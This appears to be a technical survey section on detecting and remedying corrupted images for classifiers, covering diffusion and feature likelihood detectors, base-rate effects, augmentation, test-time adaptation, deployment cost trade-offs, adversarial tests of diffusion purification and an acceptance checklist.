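Javid and colleagues compared the methods on four image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, which contains faces. They used each collection in turn as the normal data and each of the other three as the unusual data, which gave 12 pairs.

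| Score | Average AUROC | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 58.4% | 54.5% | 55.8% | not given |
| With complexity correction | 57.6% | 54.0% | 55.2% | not given |
| Typicality test | 70.1% | 71.4% | 55.8% | not given |
| Reconstruction error | 81.7% | 94.4% | 61.8% | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | 83.8% | 81.0% | 88.0% | 9.48 |
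| DUO | 89.7% | 98.6% | 87.6% | 0.28 |

DUO has the best average and is more than 30 times as fast as EigenScore. It is not reliable on every pair of datasets, since its AUROC is only 54.4% when CIFAR-100 is the normal data and CelebA the unusual data. In distinguishing 64 × 64 ImageNet pictures from house numbers and textures, its AUROC is 88.2%, compared with 73.2% for EigenScore.

The EigenScore paper reports a higher average AUROC for its method, 86.9%, but its later experiments with fixed settings give 83.4%, close to Javid and colleagues' figure. More than half of the drop comes from CIFAR-100 against CelebA, where the AUROC falls from 70.0% to 44.8%. The drop may be because Shoushtari and colleagues tuned the noise levels for the main result on a validation set.

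### Likelihood in a pretrained encoder's feature space

Likelihood detects corrupted inputs much better when computed on features than on pixels. Ding and colleagues pass each image through a pretrained network, which reduces it to a short list of features z, and train a small diffusion model on the lists from clean images. They flag an input if the log-likelihood log p(z) under this model is below a threshold. Training the diffusion model takes about 12 minutes on one GPU, and the model scores 1,500 feature lists per second.

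The normal data are ImageNet photographs, and the unusual data are four other collections, including textures and pictures of plants and animals. The table gives the average AUROC with a vision transformer (ViT) and with a variant of ResNet-50 as the encoder. The first two scores come directly from the classifier.

| Score | ViT | ResNet-50 variant |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 89.4% | 78.0% |
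| Energy | 94.9% | 71.1% |
| Distance to similar clean features | 92.5% | 89.7% |
| Feature likelihood, no labels | 95.2% | 83.2% |
| Feature likelihood, with labels | 96.4% | 84.1% |

With ViT, the generative score clearly beats the classifier's confidence but is barely better than the energy score. With the ResNet-50 variant, a simple distance to similar clean images beats the generative score by several points. The encoder matters more than which of the better scores is used. Feature likelihood without labels reaches 93.2% with DINOv2 but only 63.8% with MAE, although both networks were trained without labels.

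### Unknown classes and corrupted images

The 12 pairs and the four ImageNet comparisons mainly test whether a detector flags unfamiliar content, such as house numbers among animals and vehicles. None of them contains corrupted copies of the normal images, so an AUROC of 89.7% at detecting unfamiliar content does not measure how well DUO would detect a foggy photograph of a familiar animal.

The two targets can require opposite behaviour. A good encoder gives a clear dog and a slightly foggy dog similar features, so a feature likelihood should treat both as normal. This is desirable if the classifier still recognises the dog, but not if the purpose is to detect a dirty lens. Strong corruption could also raise the likelihood, because CLIP's embeddings move closer together as images get worse, and in the Gaussian example, moving towards the average raised the likelihood. Ding and colleagues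 did not test corruption, so it is unknown whether this happens with their encoders.

Viviers and colleagues test corruption directly, and their results are much lower than the best results on unfamiliar content. The autoencoder in their complexity test came from a method designed to detect unfamiliar content, which may be another reason for its poor average. Viviers and colleagues define a corruption as a change in fine detail that leaves a blurred copy of the image unchanged. This fits noise, but fog and brightness also change the blurred copy, so a detector built only on this definition could overlook them.

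A different question is whether the scenes behind the corruption have changed. The measure that Shoushtari and colleagues tested on faces with erased patches addresses this, using corrupted measurements alone. As a formula:

shift = ∫ average of ‖ W · ( ∇ log p_σ − ∇ log q_σ ) ‖² · σ dσ

where p_σ and q_σ are the distributions of the two diffusion models under comparison at noise level σ, and W gives more weight to parts of the image that the corruption often hides. They also tested it on MRI scans with only a quarter of the usual measurements. One model had learned from brain scans and the others from knee or prostate scans, and the estimates again closely followed those from complete images.

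The theory requires every part of the image to be visible in at least some of the inputs. The measure is also an average over many inputs, so it cannot identify individual corrupted images, although a hospital could use it to check whether a model suits its patients.

### Predicting the classifier's errors

In practice, somebody using a classifier needs to know whether its answer is wrong. If ConvNeXt-B classified 100,000 images, 10% of them with the strongest ImageNet-C corruptions, it would make about 14,500 errors on the clean images (83.9% accuracy) and 5,400 on the corrupted ones (45.6% accuracy). A perfect detector that rejected every corrupted image would prevent only 27% of these errors, and it would also discard about 4,600 correct answers.

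In 2023, Averly and Chao proposed that a detector should flag inputs that a particular classifier gets wrong. Viviers and colleagues object that every classifier then has its own criteria for rejecting data, and that the approach depends on having a good classifier already. Their objection is fair when the aim is to monitor a camera, but when the aim is to avoid wrong labels, the criteria should depend on the classifier, since ResNet-50 may mislabel a foggy picture that ConvNeXt-B labels correctly.

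The natural baseline is to use the classifier's own confidence and refuse the inputs whose highest class probability is lowest. This would remove the most errors for a given number of refusals if the probabilities were accurate, but corruption often makes classifiers overconfident.

The earlier two-feature example shows what each kind of score can miss. Suppose the true label is +1, feature 2 is 1, and corruption has moved feature 1 to −4. The clean classifier predicts −1 with almost complete confidence, so its confidence doesn't reveal the problem. A generative model's score does, because −4 is six standard deviations from the nearer class average. But the generative score would be about as high if corruption had moved feature 1 to +4, even though the classifier would then be right. An input with both features near 0 is not especially improbable under the generative model, but the classifier's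 confidence of about 50% correctly shows that its prediction is uncertain.

It is therefore reasonable to combine the two, but the AUROC values above do not show how much this would help. Ding and colleagues' comparison with confidence uses unfamiliar content, which mostly has no correct label among the classifier's classes, so nearly every answer is wrong. On corrupted images many answers are right. A suitable test would run the classifier on labelled clean and corrupted images and calculate

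AUROC = P( s(misclassified input) > s(correctly classified input) )

for the generative score, the confidence and a combination of both.

### Base rates

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms if corruption is rare. Suppose 1% of a million inputs are corrupted, and the detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%:

| | Corrupted | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
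| Inputs | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 9,500 | 49,500 | 59,000 |

Only 16% of the flagged inputs are corrupted. For half of the flags to be correct at the same true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to just under 1%. If 20% of the inputs were corrupted, 83% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

The detector in this example is also better than most of those above. If the scores of clean and corrupted inputs follow bell curves with the same spread, catching 95% of corrupted inputs at a 5% false positive rate corresponds to an AUROC of 99%. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 75%, about CovariateFlow's average on CIFAR-10-C, would catch only a quarter of the corrupted inputs at that false positive rate. It would flag about 2,500 inputs correctly and still flag 49,500 incorrectly.

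How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to the flagged pictures. Having a person check 49,500 clean pictures is expensive, whereas restoring them automatically takes computing time and may lose some accuracy.

Averaging scores over time can help when corruption lasts, as with a dirty lens. If the scores were independent, averaging them over 25 pictures would reduce their random variation to a fifth, and even the detector with an AUROC of 75% would catch over 99% of lasting corruptions at a false positive rate of 5%. Successive pictures from one camera usually show similar scenes, so the gain would be smaller in practice. Averaging does not help detect a fault that affects a single picture.

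## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

Instead of using a generative model, one can use a stronger classifier, train the classifier on images altered by simple rules, or adjust the classifier to the inputs as they arrive. The choice of remedy depends mainly on whether one can replace or retrain the classifier, how many inputs arrive together, and how varied those inputs are.

### Stronger classifiers and rule-based augmentation

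Replacing the classifier is often the most effective remedy. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, Swin-T without restoration (33.1%) is more accurate than ResNet-50 with DDA (29.7%), and ConvNeXt-B reaches 45.6%. Large pretrained networks such as DINOv3 probably do even better.

If the architecture has to stay the same, one can retrain it on altered images. AugMix sends each training photograph through several short chains of simple operations, such as shifting the picture or reducing the number of brightness levels. It then blends the results with the original:

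x_aug = m·x + (1 − m) · Σ_i w_i · c_i(x)

Here c_i is a chain of operations, the random weights w_i sum to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. An extra term in the training loss penalises differences between the classifier's predictions for the original and its altered copies.

DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced, uses neural networks to distort images. It passes each photograph through a network that normally compresses or enlarges images, and randomly disturbs that network's weights and internal values, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their sign. The result has strange colours and textures but still shows the same object. Two such networks each produce a distorted copy of the training set, and the classifier trains on both copies and the clean images. One of the two networks is an autoencoder, but DeepAugment does not depend on what the autoencoder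 has learned about images, since networks with random, untrained weights also work.

Training ResNet-50 with both methods raised its ImageNet-C accuracy by about 19 points, more than pretraining on roughly a billion labelled photographs did. Neither method uses the benchmark's own corruptions, though some of their alterations may resemble those corruptions. In Daultani and colleagues' tests, DDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 7.1 points over the same five severities. The two gains come from different studies, but the gap between them is large. The classifier trained with both methods also takes no longer to run than the original.

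Yang and colleagues compare more recent options by mCE, for which lower is better:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | mCE on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| with AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| with Mixup | 76.7% | 71.7% |
| with TrivialAugment | 76.7% | 70.3% |
| with a modern training recipe | 80.7% | 66.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B with a modern recipe | 84.0% | 53.6% |
| the same, with Suppress and Diversify | 82.9% | 50.7% |

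AugMix's gain here corresponds to about 3 points of accuracy, while Mintun and colleagues measured 8.9. Different training schedules are a likely cause, so a published gain is only a rough guide to what a new training run will achieve.

### Updating the classifier during use

The update that requires the least computation is to recompute the batch normalization mean μ and standard deviation σ from the current batch of test images. It needs no labels or further training.

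This works if the whole batch has the same corruption. Suppose a feature detector's output has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and that fog raises the mean to 3 while darkness lowers it to −3. In a batch of foggy images, subtracting the batch mean brings the values to around 0. If half the batch is foggy and half is dark, the batch mean is 0 and the standard deviation is √(1 + 3²), or about 3.2. After normalization, the foggy images have a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.32, instead of 0 and 1, so the correction fails.

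After normalization, the network multiplies each value by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Tent adjusts this scale and shift as well, to lower the average entropy of the predictions in the batch. These changes accumulate from one batch to the next. MEMO adapts to one image at a time. It makes several altered copies of the image, averages the classifier's predictions for them and changes the weights to lower the entropy of the average, much as GDA changes the image. It resets the weights before the next image.

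Yang and colleagues tested such updates on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with one corruption following another. Recomputing the statistics gave 31.5% accuracy, and Tent gave 37.3%. Two later methods, EATA and RMT, reached 42.1% and 42.2%. EATA skips inputs with uncertain predictions, and RMT learns from a slowly changing copy of the classifier.

Nam and colleagues found that entropy-based updates also make a classifier increasingly overconfident. A system that rejects inputs below a fixed confidence will therefore reject fewer and fewer of the inputs it misclassifies. The researchers' remedy, SICL, randomly changes the mean and spread of the features in an early layer and counts how often the predicted label stays the same. It cut the mismatch between confidence and accuracy by 13 percentage points on average compared with conventional corrections, and it works alongside Tent and similar methods.

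### Large batches or single inputs

How the inputs arrive can matter more than which method is best under ideal conditions. Gao and colleagues combined all 15 corruptions at severity 5 and varied the order of the images and the batch size:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.7% | 33.1% | 39.3% |
| MEMO | 24.7% | 29.5% | 37.8% |
| DDA | 29.7% | 40.0% | 44.2% |
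| Tent, batches of 64, everything shuffled | 3.9% | 44.1% | 51.9% |
| Tent, batches of 64, one corruption after another | 7.6% | 43.3% | 48.8% |
| Tent, batches of 64, images sorted by class | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Tent, one image at a time, everything shuffled | 2.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

In the row for images sorted by class, the corruptions are mixed. DDA and MEMO treat each image separately, so batch size and order do not affect them.

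With shuffled batches of 64, Tent beats DDA by 7.7 points on ConvNeXt-T, and it needs no diffusion model. But when images are sorted by class or arrive one at a time, Tent's accuracy falls below 4% on every network, in some cases almost to random guessing. This is probably because a classifier can reach zero entropy by confidently giving every image the same label. The images in a varied batch push the weights towards different labels, but a single image or a batch containing only dogs pushes them towards one label, and Tent keeps the changed weights for the next batch.

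ResNet-50 does badly even with shuffled batches of 64. Mixed corruptions are probably part of the reason, since recomputing μ and σ over the mixture lowered its accuracy to 10.3% even without Tent's entropy step. Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T avoid this problem because they compute their statistics separately for each image. But ResNet-50 also scored only 7.6% when the corruptions came one after another, which is hard to reconcile with the 37.3% that Tent reached in Yang and colleagues' test. That test must also have used a network with batch normalization, because recomputing the statistics helped. Tent's settings, such as the size of each update, may explain the difference. Gao and colleagues warn that such methods are sensitive to their settings.

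As a rule, updating the classifier requires large, varied batches, while restoration works on a single input. A website that receives thousands of unrelated photographs an hour can form such batches, but a factory camera that photographs the same product all morning cannot, nor can a phone app that classifies one picture at a time. MEMO is an exception because it updates the classifier for a single image, but it lowered the accuracy of Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T. Researchers have designed later methods, such as SAR, for small and ordered batches, so classifier updates may work better than Tent's results suggest.

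Niu and colleagues also distinguish methods that change the model's state from those that only use more computation on each input. A classifier that keeps its updates benefits from every earlier image and can follow a slow change, such as a lens getting dirtier over weeks. DDA starts again with each image, so the thousandth foggy picture takes as much computation as the first. Gao and colleagues expect updating both the input and the classifier to work better than updating either alone, but did not test this.

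### A deployment example

Suppose a service classifies a million images, one in ten of which has severity 5 corruption, and a perfect detector sends only the corrupted ones to DDA. ResNet-50 labels 76.6% of clean images and 18.7% of corrupted ones correctly, so without restoration its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 76.6% + 0.1 × 18.7% = 70.8%

DDA raises the second figure to 29.7% and the total to 71.9%. ConvNeXt-B scores 80.1% without any restoration.

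At 13.5 seconds per image, restoring all one million images would take 3,750 GPU-hours, and restoring a tenth of them takes 375. Restoring that tenth with DDA gives ResNet-50 about 11,000 more correct answers, which is roughly two minutes of GPU time per additional correct answer. Switching to ConvNeXt-B gives about 92,600 more. ConvNeXt-B needs around four times as much computation per image as ResNet-50, but still far less than DDA.

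This result depends mostly on clean accuracy because most of the images are clean. ConvNeXt-B would score 75.5% even if it got every corrupted image wrong. ResNet-50 with DDA would score about 74% even if all the corrupted images had noise, the type of corruption on which DDA works best.

A faster restorer solves the problem of computing time but changes accuracy little. The distilled version of Decorruptor, with four restorations per image, would take about 4 GPU-hours to process the 100,000 corrupted images and would bring ResNet-50's accuracy to 72.2%.

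Real detectors also send clean images to be restored, so we need to know how much accuracy restoration costs on those. Measurements with two other diffusion purifiers, DC and SSNI, give an idea. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, ran both on 256 clean ImageNet photographs and then applied ResNet-50, which labelled 69.5% correctly after DC and 72.3% after SSNI. Compared with ResNet-50's usual 76.6%, the losses are about 7 and 4 points. If c is the share of corrupted images, the gain from restoration in percentage points is

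gain = c · TPR · 11.0 − (1 − c) · FPR · loss

where TPR and FPR are the detector's true and false positive rates, and 11.0 is DDA's gain on corrupted images. The table uses the larger loss, 7.1 points:

| System | Overall accuracy | GPU-hours for restoration |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no restoration | 70.8% | 0 |
| ResNet-50, perfect detector | 71.9% | 375 |
| ResNet-50, TPR 95%, FPR 5% | 71.5% | 525 |
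| ResNet-50, TPR 25%, FPR 5% | 70.8% | 263 |
| ResNet-50, restore everything | 65.5% | 3,750 |
| ConvNeXt-B, no restoration | 80.1% | 0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, perfect detector | 80.5% | 375 |

A detector with an AUROC of 75% achieves a TPR of about 25% at an FPR of 5%, and at that level false alarms cancel the whole gain from restoration. Restoring every image raises overall accuracy only if more than 39% of the images are corrupted, or more than 28% with the smaller loss. DDA itself may lose less accuracy on clean images, because it averages the predictions for the original and restored images.

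Restoration therefore makes most sense when the classifier cannot be changed (for example, because another company supplies it), inputs arrive one at a time, and noise is the main problem. If the classifier can be replaced or retrained, it is better to do that first and then measure how much restoration improves accuracy.

### Deliberate attacks

Diffusion purification began as a defence against adversarial attacks, but weak tests have exaggerated how well it protects against them. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) explains that published robustness figures can be far too high when the test attack ignores part of the purification process, such as its randomness. It cites a 2025 re-evaluation, *DiffBreak* (Kassis and colleagues), which found attacks that defeat standard diffusion purification.

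In 2026, Lin and colleagues measured how much a defence weakens when the attacker knows about it. A vision-language model had to pick the right product on 60 simulated shop pages. With a version of DC in place, the model was right on 87.5% of the attacked pages when the attacker did not know about the defence, and on 57.5% when the attacker did. With moderate JPEG compression, which takes much less computation, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3%. DC still did better than compression, but 57.5% is only an upper bound because a stronger attack could lower it.

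Accuracy on ImageNet-C is not evidence of protection against attackers, because it measures average performance rather than the worst case. DiffPure, for example, defends against adversarial attacks but lowers accuracy on corrupted images. Anyone who expects attacks needs a separate test in which the attacker knows the defence.

### An acceptance checklist

Before putting a remedy into use, one should check six things.

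1. The test includes corruptions that were absent from training and tuning. Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, report an mCE 10.1% lower than AugMix's on ImageNet-C, but they trained a separate copy of the network for each of the 15 corruptions and tested each copy on its own corruption. AugMix had seen none of them. In use, somebody would also have to identify the corruption to pick the right copy.

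2. Clean accuracy is acceptable after the remedy, measured on the actual task and with the final settings. DeepAugment slightly lowered ResNet-50's error on 200 ImageNet classes, from 7.9% to 7.5%, but raised it from 27.2% to 30.5% on Hendrycks and colleagues' ordinary shopfront pictures. Resizing matters too. In Lin and colleagues' tests on questions about text in photographs, a purifier cost 4.0 points of clean accuracy at full resolution and 35.7 points when it first shrank the picture to 256 × 256 pixels. The lower figure also relied on a vote over 20 purified copies, so the number of copies has to be the same in the test as in use.

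3. There are results for each corruption, because an average can hide large losses. Yang and colleagues applied Suppress and Diversify to CCNet, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Its average score in bad conditions changed by only −0.3 points, but it rose by 5.2 points at night and fell by 5.4 in rain.

4. The remedy beats a baseline that has no generative model and the same costs. Lin and colleagues compare each purifier with the strongest JPEG compression that loses no more clean accuracy than the purifier does. Computation should match as well. In the 13.5 seconds that DDA takes, a GPU could run ConvNeXt-B hundreds of times, so a fair rival might average the predictions of several strong classifiers.

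5. The gain is larger than its margin of error. If a remedy changes whether the answer is right on 20% of the images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(0.2/n). With 1,000 images, the 95% margin is ±2.8 points, and with 10,000 it is ±0.9. Small tests can leave the main question open. DC's developers reported 74.5% clean accuracy, and Lin and colleagues got 69.5% with the same code. The two figures are statistically compatible, because the 95% interval for 256 images runs from 63.6% to 74.9%. The loss on clean images could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 13 points.

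6. The remedy works on real degraded pictures. Suppress and Diversify raised the scores of six street-scene networks by an average of about 4 points on synthetic corruptions. On ACDC, a collection of real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness, the average gain was less than 1 point. Most of that came from a single network, and two of the six got slightly worse. A few hundred labelled pictures from the camera in question, kept out of all training and tuning, would reveal a shortfall in accuracy of more than about 5 points.
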